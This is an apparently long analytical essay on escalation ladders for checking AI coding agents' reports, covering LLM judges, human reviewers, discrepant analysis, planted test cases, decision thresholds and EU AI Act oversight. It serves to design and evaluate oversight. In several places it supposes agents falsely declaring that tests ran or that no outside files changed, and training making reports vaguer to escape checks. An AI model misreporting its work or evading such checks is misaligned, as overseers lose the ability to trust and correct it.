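### Newer and more expensive judges

Designers usually put the newest or most expensive model at the top of the ladder. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 cost twice as much per judgment as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol scored 1.1 points higher on 4,850 pooled items. The older GPT-5.2 also scored slightly higher than GPT-6, at about a third of the price. The researchers calculated afterwards that a cascade from Jev to Sol would have scored 91.2% at 17% of GPT-6's cost, but they had not fixed the threshold in advance.

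Sol's lead over GPT-6 doesn't show that Sol is the better judge. The two models tied on JudgeBench and were almost level on RewardBench. Nearly all of the lead came from a set of questions about whether supplied evidence supports an answer, and that set's labels were unreliable. A member of the research team re-examined 26 answers in the set that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged, and found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them. The safer conclusion is that an operator who chose GPT-6 over Sol would have paid double for no measurable gain.

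Even a model that leads on other tests can be a poor judge when nobody can check the answer mechanically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

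Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But it gives an operator little reason to expect that escalating such a question to Opus 5 or Sol would settle it.

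Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would match the preferred choice 77% of the time. People were therefore better judges here, but escalating a pair to one of them would still contradict the recorded choice nearly a quarter of the time. Agreement was even lower before the researchers discussed the proposals and the team kept only the confident judgments. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* objects that both sides had too little to work with, since the researchers seem to have spent about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores.

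Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how closely each one answered it. This weakness resembles the trouble with vague criteria. How closely a proposal answers a question is easy to judge from the text, but it is only part of what makes research worth doing.

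Models do much better at research when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models worked on eight AI research problems by designing experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and drawing conclusions from the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the margin of error allows for a much smaller advantage. Opus 5.5 is not one of the models named above, and its task was not to judge proposals, so this result isn't directly comparable with those from TASTE. But each experiment in TasteVal returned a result that could expose a bad idea, while a judge in TASTE had only the text of the proposals. An LLM judge that can rerun an agent's tests is closer to the position of the models in TasteVal, while a more expensive judge that only rereads the agent's report has the same limitation as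 the judges in TASTE.

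## How can one find out whether a higher tier is more reliable?

An engineer who reruns an agent's tests should judge better than a model that only rereads the report, but operators seldom have the data to confirm this. When the engineer closes a case, the operator usually records the engineer's verdict as the correct answer. If the operator later scores every tier against those records, the engineer gets 100% regardless of accuracy, and the lower tiers lose a point whenever they disagreed with the engineer, even if they were right.

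Scoring judges against the engineer's verdicts can make a better judge look worse. Suppose the engineer is right on 90 of 100 declarations, and the operator tries out two new judges. Both are right on the same 90, but the first is also right on 2 of the engineer's 10 mistakes and the second on 8. Their true scores are 92 and 98, but by the engineer's verdicts they score 98 and 92. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that on yes-or-no questions this reversal always happens when the judges are right wherever the source of the answers is right.

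The problem is common in research on LLM judges. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections to it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 folders of code used to test a judge, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its results therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

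### Why the overturn rate proves little

Operators usually know the overturn rate, the share of the lower tier's verdicts that the higher tier reverses. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 flags and withdraw five, an overturn rate of 5%. One reviews a check whose flags are 95% right and makes no mistakes. The other reviews a check whose flags are 60% right, withdraws five at random and approves the rest unread.

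| | Correct flags before review | Correct flags withdrawn | Wrong flags withdrawn | Right verdicts after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 95 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Rubber stamp | 60 | 3 | 2 | 59 |

The overturn rate is 5% in both cases, even though the first reviewer removed every error and the second made the results slightly worse. The rate counts every verdict a reviewer changes, whether the change corrects an error or introduces one. The gain from escalating is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors.

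The overturn rate limits how much a reviewer can change accuracy. A reviewer who reverses 5% of verdicts can raise or lower it by at most five percentage points. If the operator learns from separate inspections that about 40 of the 100 flags are wrong, a reviewer who withdrew only five must have left at least about 35 wrong flags standing. Without such inspections, a low overturn rate could mean that the original check was good or that the reviewer was careless. A high rate doesn't prove diligence either, since a reviewer can reach it by dismissing flags unread.

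### Checking only the disagreements

An operator who can inspect only a few cases may want to choose those where two tiers disagree. Medical researchers have long evaluated new diagnostic tests this way, and they call the method discrepant analysis. They run a new test and an established one on every specimen, accept the result as true when the two agree, and use a third test to decide when they differ. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* used this method because of "budgetary and time constraints".

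The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains the flaw with a hypothetical group of 220 people whose true condition is known.

| New test | Established test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
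| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |
| Total | | 220 | 51 | 169 |

The new test detects 44 of the 51 people with the condition, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. Under discrepant analysis, researchers give the third test only to the nine people on whom the first two tests disagree. The first two tests both missed the same six ill people and both flagged the same healthy person, so the researchers will misclassify these seven even if the third test is perfect. The new test then appears to have detected 45 of 46 ill people, a sensitivity of 97.8%.

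Agreement between the two tests also appears to rise, from 95.9% to 99.5%. It can't fall, because nobody reopens a case on which the tests agreed. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise it. With these nine disagreements, a coin would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

Discrepant analysis overstates the new test's sensitivity by more when the two tests make the same mistakes. If they had missed people independently, about 1.5 of the 51 would have been missed by both, instead of six. Discrepant analysis would then have put the new test's sensitivity at about 89%, which is about three points too high instead of eleven.

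Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, warned that the estimates are too high even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. Defenders of the method argued that its estimates of specificity had little bias, usually less than estimates from comparing the new test with the older method alone. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected this and made the more basic objection that a new test should not help determine the truth against which researchers score it.

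The defenders' claim holds in the FDA's example. The new test's true specificity is 99.4%. Discrepant analysis gives 100%, which is closer than the 97.2% from comparing the new test with the established test alone. But discrepant analysis makes the estimate of sensitivity worse, and an operator who fears false reports of success cares mostly about sensitivity. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias is usually upward, and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many specimens are abnormal.

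Researchers still revise results in this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further tests on 62 discrepant results, after which agreement on positives "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also reports an investigation of discrepant results, but does not use the findings to recalculate the panel's performance.

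A ladder with an arbitrator produces the same misleading data automatically. In the earlier example, where two judges each made 100 mistakes and shared 45 of them, even a perfect arbitrator would leave those 45 in the final record as correct answers. Scored against that record, each judge would appear to have made only 55 mistakes. To avoid this, the FDA recommends using a reliable reference test on the disagreements and on at least a sample of the agreements.

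### Establishing the truth on a sample

To compare two tiers, an operator needs cases whose correct answers come from neither tier. The operator can pick escalated declarations at random and establish the truth by a more laborious method, such as rerunning the tests on a clean machine or comparing the whole disk with an earlier copy. The operator must also record the lower tier's best guess for each case, because the higher tier is more reliable only if it is right more often than those guesses.

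Suppose the lower tier's best guesses are right on 60% of the escalated declarations and the higher tier is right on 75%. If the operator scores each tier on a separate group of cases, it needs about 150 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 per group, the chance is only a little over a third.

Fewer cases are needed when both tiers judge the same ones and tend to be right or wrong together. If only the higher tier is right on 20% of cases and only the lower tier is right on 5%, about 85 cases are enough to detect the difference. Smaller differences require far more cases. If the tiers judge separate groups, telling 60% accuracy from 65% requires nearly 1,500 cases per group.

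The operator can calculate the gain from escalating using only the escalated cases, but also needs a random sample of the cases the lower tier kept. That sample can reveal false declarations that the lower tier let through. If the higher tier judges the sample too, the operator can see whether the higher tier would do better on its own.

The operator then has to weight each sample by its group's share of all declarations. Suppose a ladder keeps 8,000 of 10,000 declarations and escalates 2,000, and the operator checks 150 from each group. The ladder's verdict is right on 143 of the kept cases and 112 of the escalated ones. Pooling the samples gives an accuracy of 85%, which is too low because escalated cases make up half the pooled sample but only a fifth of all declarations. The weighted accuracy is 0.8 × 95.3% + 0.2 × 74.7%, or about 91%.

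Random samples work poorly when false declarations are rare. In the earlier example with 100,000 declarations a day, the log check let through only 10 false ones among 94,915 kept cases. A random sample of 150 would almost certainly contain none of them. Finding none would rule out only rates above about 2%, or about 1,900 missed declarations a day.

### Planted cases, blind re-review and later outcomes

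An operator can get around this rarity by planting cases with known answers, for instance by altering a file outside the project during an agent's run and leaving the agent's report unchanged. Some planted declarations should be true, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything gets a perfect score, as a tester could have in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 people.

The planted cases should enter at the bottom of the ladder. If the operator puts them straight into the engineer's queue, they may be much easier than the cases the log check normally escalates, in which case the engineer's score will overstate how reliable the engineer is on escalated cases. Starting at the bottom also lets the operator measure how many false declarations the log check misses.

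Planting too many cases at once can change how carefully people look. In the queue of 5,085 flags, adding 150 false declarations in one day would raise the share of correct flags from 1.8% to 4.6%, which might make the engineers more alert. Adding five a day for a month would hardly change the share. With either schedule, the operator can plant only the kinds of falsehood they think of, so the test won't reveal a blind spot they share with the engineers.

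Blind re-review can use real cases instead, by having people who haven't seen the earlier verdict judge a sample of closed cases. The operator has to remove the previous reviewer's notes and mix in some cases the lower tier didn't flag, because reviewers who know that every case was flagged will expect to find problems. The new reviewers also need more time or better evidence than the original ones had. Otherwise a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and reviewers who agree may have made the same mistake.

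Re-examining apparent mistakes can also expose errors in the answer key. Li and colleagues checked 26 and found that the key was wrong in 24. To measure automation bias, the operator can randomly assign engineers to judge the same cases with or without the lower tier's verdict. If accuracy drops among those who see it, the higher tier is losing some of its value by following the lower one.

Later events sometimes show whether a tier was right. A plugin that an agent called ready may hang, or a customer may report that a promised refund never arrived. To compare tiers this way, the operator needs a record of what each one decided at the time, and has to follow up the cases they dismissed as well as those they upheld.

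The verdict affects which mistakes come to light. If the engineer passes faulty code, users may find the fault. If the engineer rejects sound code, nobody runs it and the mistake stays hidden, so the engineer seems to make only the first kind of error. Running a random sample of the rejected code in a test environment would reveal the second kind. Some false declarations never cause a visible failure, so later outcomes can't replace inspections entirely.

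### Auditing people and a judge against the same labels

Few organisations have published such comparisons from daily operations. One exception is *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026), which covers agents that answer customers' questions for individual businesses. A human reviewer and an LLM judge independently give verdicts on each sampled conversation. If they disagree, the case goes to a stronger reviewer, who sees both verdicts and the judge's reasoning.

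Auditors then checked the people and the judge against the same labels. Luo and Gao measured performance by net detection rate, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A check that flags 80% of real failures and 20% of good conversations scores 0.6. A check that flags both at the same rate scores zero because its flags don't help distinguish failures from good conversations.

The study separated failures that the agent could have avoided from gaps in the information the business had supplied.

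| | Avoidable failures by the agent | Gaps in the business's information |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, first audit | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| LLM judge, final audit | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human reviewers, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

In the final audit, people did slightly better than the judge on the agent's failures, but the judge did better on gaps in the business's information. Luo and Gao suggest that machines may be good at systematically checking a conversation against a company's records. They had no margins of error for these differences. They also call the human side a "human co-pilot", so those reviewers may have had the judge's help. Still, on these figures, a company that always ranked one above the other would have been wrong on one of the two questions.

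The first audit may be the more useful warning. The judge had been in use for over a year, and measurements of its separate parts looked acceptable, but it was no better than chance at detecting the agent's failures. The company discovered this only when it measured the whole system against audited labels.

The combined process was better than either the judge or the people alone at deciding whether an agent had completed its task. For one agent, the judge was right 75.6% of the time, the people 67.9% and the combined process 82.1%. For another, the judge and the people were each right 75.0% of the time and the combined process 81.7%. These differences also lack margins of error.

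The auditors are the company's best annotators, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. Nobody in the process audits the experts, so every score in the table depends on the experts being right. Luo and Gao acknowledge that the reference is fallible, and that reviewers revised some expert-approved labels after looking into disagreements.

The company tests its reviewers every two weeks on cases with settled answers, and also places unannounced test cases, called "golden jobs", in their normal queue. It reassigned reviewers more than 70 times because of the regular tests. On one product, the share of information gaps that reviewers caught rose from 24% to 81% after an investigation. Other changes may have contributed to the rise, but a reviewer tier that caught only 24% of these gaps was clearly not reliable enough to settle cases.

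Late in the study, the human reviewers' labels began to match the auditors' on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. This seems right, because the record would look the same whether the reviewers had stopped making mistakes or the auditors had stopped finding them.

### What can be learned with fewer labels

An operator can detect some mistakes without knowing any correct answers. If two judges disagree about whether a declaration is true, one of them must be wrong. Two judges who disagree on 110 of 1,000 declarations have made at least 110 mistakes between them. If the operator requires each judge to be at least 95% accurate, the two may make at most 100 mistakes in total, so at least one has failed the requirement.

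*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to questions with more than two answers. For every possible number of correct answers of each type, a program checks whether all the judges could meet the required accuracy. If they couldn't in any of these cases, it raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault, and judges who agree on a wrong answer don't trigger it.

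The paper's demonstration appears to contain an error. From two graders' verdicts (A, B or tie) on 25 comparisons, it concludes that the graders can't both be right more than half the time on each answer. But the published counts allow for both to meet that standard. If the correct answers were 7 As, 13 Bs and 5 ties, one grader could have got 5 As, 10 Bs and 5 ties right, and the other 4, 13 and 3. The general logic is still sound, but an operator should check an implementation before relying on its alarms.

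An operator can also combine a few expensive human verdicts with many cheap ones from an LLM judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes two-stage sampling, in which the judge rates every case and people rate a random subset. The operator then corrects the judge's overall average by subtracting the average difference between the judge's ratings and the human ratings on that subset. If the judge passes 90% of declarations overall, but passes eight percentage points more of the subset than people do, the corrected estimate is 82%. Because the subset is random, the correction works on average even if the judge is badly biased.

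The number of human reviews saved depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the LLM judge's ratings predict. Suppose an operator wants the precision of 200 human reviews and *R*² is 0.7. The operator then needs 65 human reviews with 2,000 LLM ratings, or 100 with 400 LLM ratings. However many LLM ratings the operator collects, at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human reviews are still needed.

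The operator can reduce the number of human reviews a little further by concentrating them on the kinds of case where the judge predicts human judgments poorly. In Kim's calculations, the reduction was up to 12.9% when the judge was very good on one kind of case and poor on another, but only about 2% when the contrast was moderate.

Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard, so the method estimates what people would have said about all the cases but can't show whether they were right. To test an engineer at the top of a ladder, the operator would need to replace the human ratings with inspections and use the cheaper verdicts only to extend the inspection results to more cases.

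Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many true labels an LLM judge can save. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test succeeds at its task, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. For example, if an operator needs 150 inspections to estimate an engineer's accuracy without a judge, they will still need at least 75 with the help of an LLM judge that is no more accurate than the engineer.

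Larger savings are possible if judging the work is much easier than doing it. In experiments on two sets of test questions, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

A judge that is usually right does not necessarily reduce the number of inspections an operator needs. If 90% of an agent's declarations are true, a judge that passes all of them is right 90% of the time. But because it gives every declaration the same verdict, it can't help the operator find the false ones, and the operator needs as many inspections as before.

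## What should be done when no tier can settle the case?

On most ladders the last verdict decides the case, whichever tier gives it. But testing may show that even the top tier does little better than guessing on some declarations, which leaves little reason to follow that rule for them. The operator still has to release the code or hold it back. One way to choose is to treat each verdict as evidence that raises or lowers the chance that the declaration is false, and then weigh that chance against the harm that a wrong release or a wrong hold would do.

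### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose a declaration has a probability *p* of being false. If the operator rejects it, for example by holding the code back, they make a wrong accusation with probability 1 − *p*. If they accept it, they miss a falsehood with probability *p*. Rejecting costs less on average when:

*p* > cost of a wrong accusation / (cost of a wrong accusation + cost of a missed falsehood)

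If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a falsehood is ten times as bad as making a wrong accusation, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

In the earlier example with 10,000 declarations, a flagged declaration had a 30% chance of being false. The chance rose to 77% if an independent second tier upheld the flag, but only to 36% if the second tier tended to agree with the first. The same counts give the chance that a declaration is false after the second tier withdraws the flag.

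| What the operator knows | Chance that the declaration is false | Both errors cost the same | A missed falsehood costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 30% | Accept | Reject |
| The independent tier upholds it | 77% | Reject | Reject |
| The independent tier withdraws it | 8.6% | Accept | Accept |
| The agreeing tier upholds it | 36% | Accept | Reject |
| The agreeing tier withdraws it | 6.6% | Accept | Accept |

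An operator who always followed the last verdict would reject every declaration with an upheld flag. With the agreeing tier, this is a mistake if rejecting a true declaration is as bad as accepting a false one, because 64% of those declarations are true.

There is no point in escalating to a tier if none of its possible verdicts would change the action. The table shows that this is the case at equal costs, where the operator should accept a flagged declaration whatever the agreeing tier decides. When a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 4.8%. Even a withdrawn flag leaves more risk than that, which is why both tiers did worse than upholding every flag.

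It is also not worth escalating to a tier that would give a given verdict about as often whether the declaration was true or false. Its verdict would hardly change the probability that the declaration is true, so it could change the decision only if the case was already very close to the threshold, where the two actions have nearly the same expected loss.

Each test rules out only one tier, not the tiers above it, so an operator who gains nothing from a second LLM judge can skip it and go straight to an inspection.

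A tier that can change the action may still not be worth consulting. If a missed falsehood does ten times as much harm as a wrong accusation, rejecting all 1,350 flagged declarations does as much harm as 950 wrong accusations. Sending them to the independent tier reduces that to 895, a saving of about 0.04 of a wrong accusation per flag. If a wrong accusation wastes ten minutes, the review is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 25 seconds per flag. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is worthwhile at up to 100 seconds per flag.

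In practice, the operator may know only that the chance is between, say, 15% and 60%. That is enough to reject the declaration if the threshold is 9%, but not if it is 50%. With the 50% threshold, the case is unresolved if no practical check would narrow the range.

### "Unresolved" as a recorded outcome

The operator can record such a case as unresolved and apply a default action chosen in advance. The record should include each tier's verdict, the missing evidence and the default applied. If someone later finds that evidence, such as a backup of a lost disk, they can reopen the case. Recording a guess as "true" or "false" would spoil the data for testing the tiers, because the guess would look like an established answer.

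It is better to choose the default before the case arises, because an engineer who has to choose it an hour before a product launch has a reason to prefer acceptance.

Any default for unresolved cases hurts someone. Suppose 20 of 100 unresolved declarations are false. Accepting all of them lets through 20 false declarations, while rejecting all of them penalises 80 honest declarers. Accepting does less harm if the two errors are equally bad, but rejecting does less if missing a false declaration is ten times as bad as penalising an honest declarer.

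But the 20% may not stay fixed, because people can respond to the default. Suppose a contractor runs a coding agent for a client, and a log check flags 80% of false declarations and 20% of true ones. If the client accepts declarations that have no log, a dishonest contractor can lose the log to avoid the 80% risk of being flagged. If the client rejects them, losing the log never helps, and honest contractors have a strong reason to keep theirs.

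The same thing could happen without any plan to deceive. If developers reward an agent when its reports are accepted, and reports too vague to check are accepted, training may make its reports vaguer.

The strict default is still unfair to an honest contractor whose disk fails. The client could soften it by asking who was responsible for keeping the evidence. The default would then apply to a contractor who agreed to keep a log and has none, but not when the client's own logging system broke down.

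Sometimes a third action works tolerably well whichever answer is true. If nobody can tell whether an agent changed files outside its project, the operator can restore those files from a copy made before the job. That may take a few minutes, and it makes the answer much less important. A server manufacturer that can't tell whether a buyer has working machines could pause further shipments until the buyer runs the machines for an inspector, but an honest buyer with an unfinished data centre would lose months.

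### Choosing a check by the evidence it can add

Before marking a case as unresolved, the operator should consider what is still needed to settle it. A ladder sends every undecided case to the same next tier, even though cases may be undecided for different reasons.

| What is missing | Example | Where to send the case |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion that follows from evidence already available | "This script cannot write outside the project folder", when the operator has the script | A model that reasons at greater length, or a trial run |
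| A fact that the records don't contain | "I changed nothing outside the project folder", when the log covers only part of the disk | A new measurement, such as comparing the whole disk with an earlier copy |
| An agreed meaning | "The code is ready for production" | Whoever sets the standard for production |
| Evidence that no longer exists | "I ran the tests before delivery", when someone has wiped the machine and its logs | Nobody: record it as unresolved and apply the default |

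One useful way to sort cases is by what would resolve a disagreement between two careful reviewers. If more thought would resolve it, the case needs reasoning. If they would want to look at something they haven't seen, it needs a measurement. If they already agree on every fact, they probably disagree about the criterion.

Until somebody chooses a standard for "ready for production", there may be no correct answer to find. A product manager who chooses one isn't more accurate than the engineer, but the manager's decision can settle this case and later ones like it. A stronger model would probably apply a standard of its own, and might apply a different one next time.

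A case can also be sent to the wrong kind of check. A reasoning model might give a persuasive argument that a file could not have changed, when comparing two copies would show that it did. Rerunning tests shows whether they pass now, but not whether the agent ran them before reporting that they passed.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes a similar way to divide government decisions between people and algorithms, based on how much discretion a decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. An algorithm that has performed well can make decisions governed by fixed rules largely on its own. People should decide alone when a decision involves conflicting goals and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In other cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps them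 decide better.

### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

When the cases are all of one kind, an operator can divide them by the AI's confidence instead. Agarwal and colleagues designed their fact-checking experiment to find the best division. They used statements from a database based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. They adjusted its scores to match the actual frequencies, so that, for instance, about 70% of the statements with a score of 0.7 were true.

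In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability for each one, could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI (73.3%).

The totals are similar, but the results differed greatly depending on how confident the AI was. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a chance below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow the AI.

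People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting people's neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%, though this seems to have made their own judgments only slightly worse.

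In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged statements under five arrangements.

| Who decided | What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The AI when it was confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| The AI when it was confident, people otherwise | Only the average probability for the cases sent to them | 74.7% |
| People, in every case | One of three probabilities, for likely false, uncertain or likely true | 72.5% |
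| People, in every case | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, in every case | Only the share of all statements that were true | 68.9% |

The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, with the AI's prediction shown. It beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Like any useful escalation, it sent people only the cases they were more likely than the AI to get right.

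Showing the prediction added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence against the advice to hide a verdict until the reviewer has judged the case. An unsure AI's prediction carries little information, and under this policy nobody saw a confident prediction that was wrong. People also saw a probability rather than a verdict, and a reviewer who reads "57% likely to be true" has less reason to stop looking than an engineer who reads that every claim is true.

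The experiment didn't test whether people do better if they judge first and see the prediction afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a program combining people's answers with the AI's scores would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly more often than the best policy. But those people had already seen the AI's scores, so the estimate doesn't show what an independent first judgment would add.

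An operator who escalates only uncertain cases can therefore probably hide the prediction from the reviewer with little loss of accuracy. Hiding it also makes the reviewer's reliability easier to measure. If people have to decide every case, hiding the prediction altogether is much worse, and here it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

The policy also treats both errors as equally bad. If accepting a false statement were ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, a statement should be accepted only when its chance of being false is below about 9%, so an 80% chance of being true would not be enough. The operator would then have to change which cases count as confident.

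Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the division would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would add only 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy. Even that may be optimistic, because the estimate assumes that people would do as well on the statements that leave Sol unsure as they did on those that left GPT-4o unsure, and Sol's may be harder. Also, 12 of the 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

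### Reasons for a person who adds no accuracy

A gain of 0.4 points would seldom justify a human tier, but accuracy isn't the only reason to have one. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles besides correcting errors, including justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and providing accountability.

Suppose a client refuses to pay the contractor because an LLM judge flagged the agent's report. The contractor can question a manager, complain about them, or name them in a lawsuit. A manager who has to answer for the refusal has a reason to make sure the escalation ladder works.

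The contractor may also want to explain that the client asked for the outside change by telephone. No log contains that conversation, so a hearing can bring in new evidence. Even when it doesn't, people about to lose money can reasonably expect someone to listen to them and give reasons. But the person listening has to be able to act on what they hear, so a hearing that never changed any outcome would be hard to defend.

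The best reason to escalate a case may be that the higher tier has the authority to change the rule. Suppose the log check wrongly flags 40 declarations a day because a backup program writes to the same disk. A manager who exempts the backup program removes all 40 false flags, even if they are no better than the LLM judge at assessing individual flags. A test that counts correct verdicts on escalated cases does not measure this benefit.

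### What Article 14 requires

European law protects a person's control over AI systems, but it doesn't require that person to be more accurate than the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads this as a duty to ensure that a person can override the system, not just that one is present.

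Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already in use when the duty starts are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category.

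For remote biometric identification, Article 14 goes further and forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. The FBI examiner who verified the fingerprint match with Mayfield already knew that a colleague had declared it.

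Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

### Green's critique and some replies

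Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and shift blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the staff who use it.

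Police in Detroit, for example, arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen the system, which the chief had acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in the Loomis case, which allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending as long as the estimate didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. As Green points out, there is no reason to use an estimate that can't alter any decision, a conclusion that also follows from the stopping rule for escalation.

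One reply is that Green's conclusion about people's abilities is too sweeping. The law students who checked default judgments did better with an AI assistant than without one, and usually better than the assistant alone. Green accepts that good design can improve oversight but wants agencies to prove first that the oversight works. They would test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and publish a written justification. They could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. The standard is demanding, but it is hard to object to testing a safeguard before relying on it.

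People may also oversee a system better when they don't take part in each of its decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a system can have a person involved in every decision and still lack effective oversight, while someone who monitors it and can intervene may provide more protection. Crootof and colleagues similarly want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

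Green's evidence on errors also does little to weaken the case for hearings and for authority over the rules. The argument about blame does limit the case for accountability, because naming a responsible person helps only if that person controls what went wrong. If a log never covered the whole disk, the manager who chose the logging system and can replace it should answer for the gap, rather than an engineer who can only approve or reject reports.
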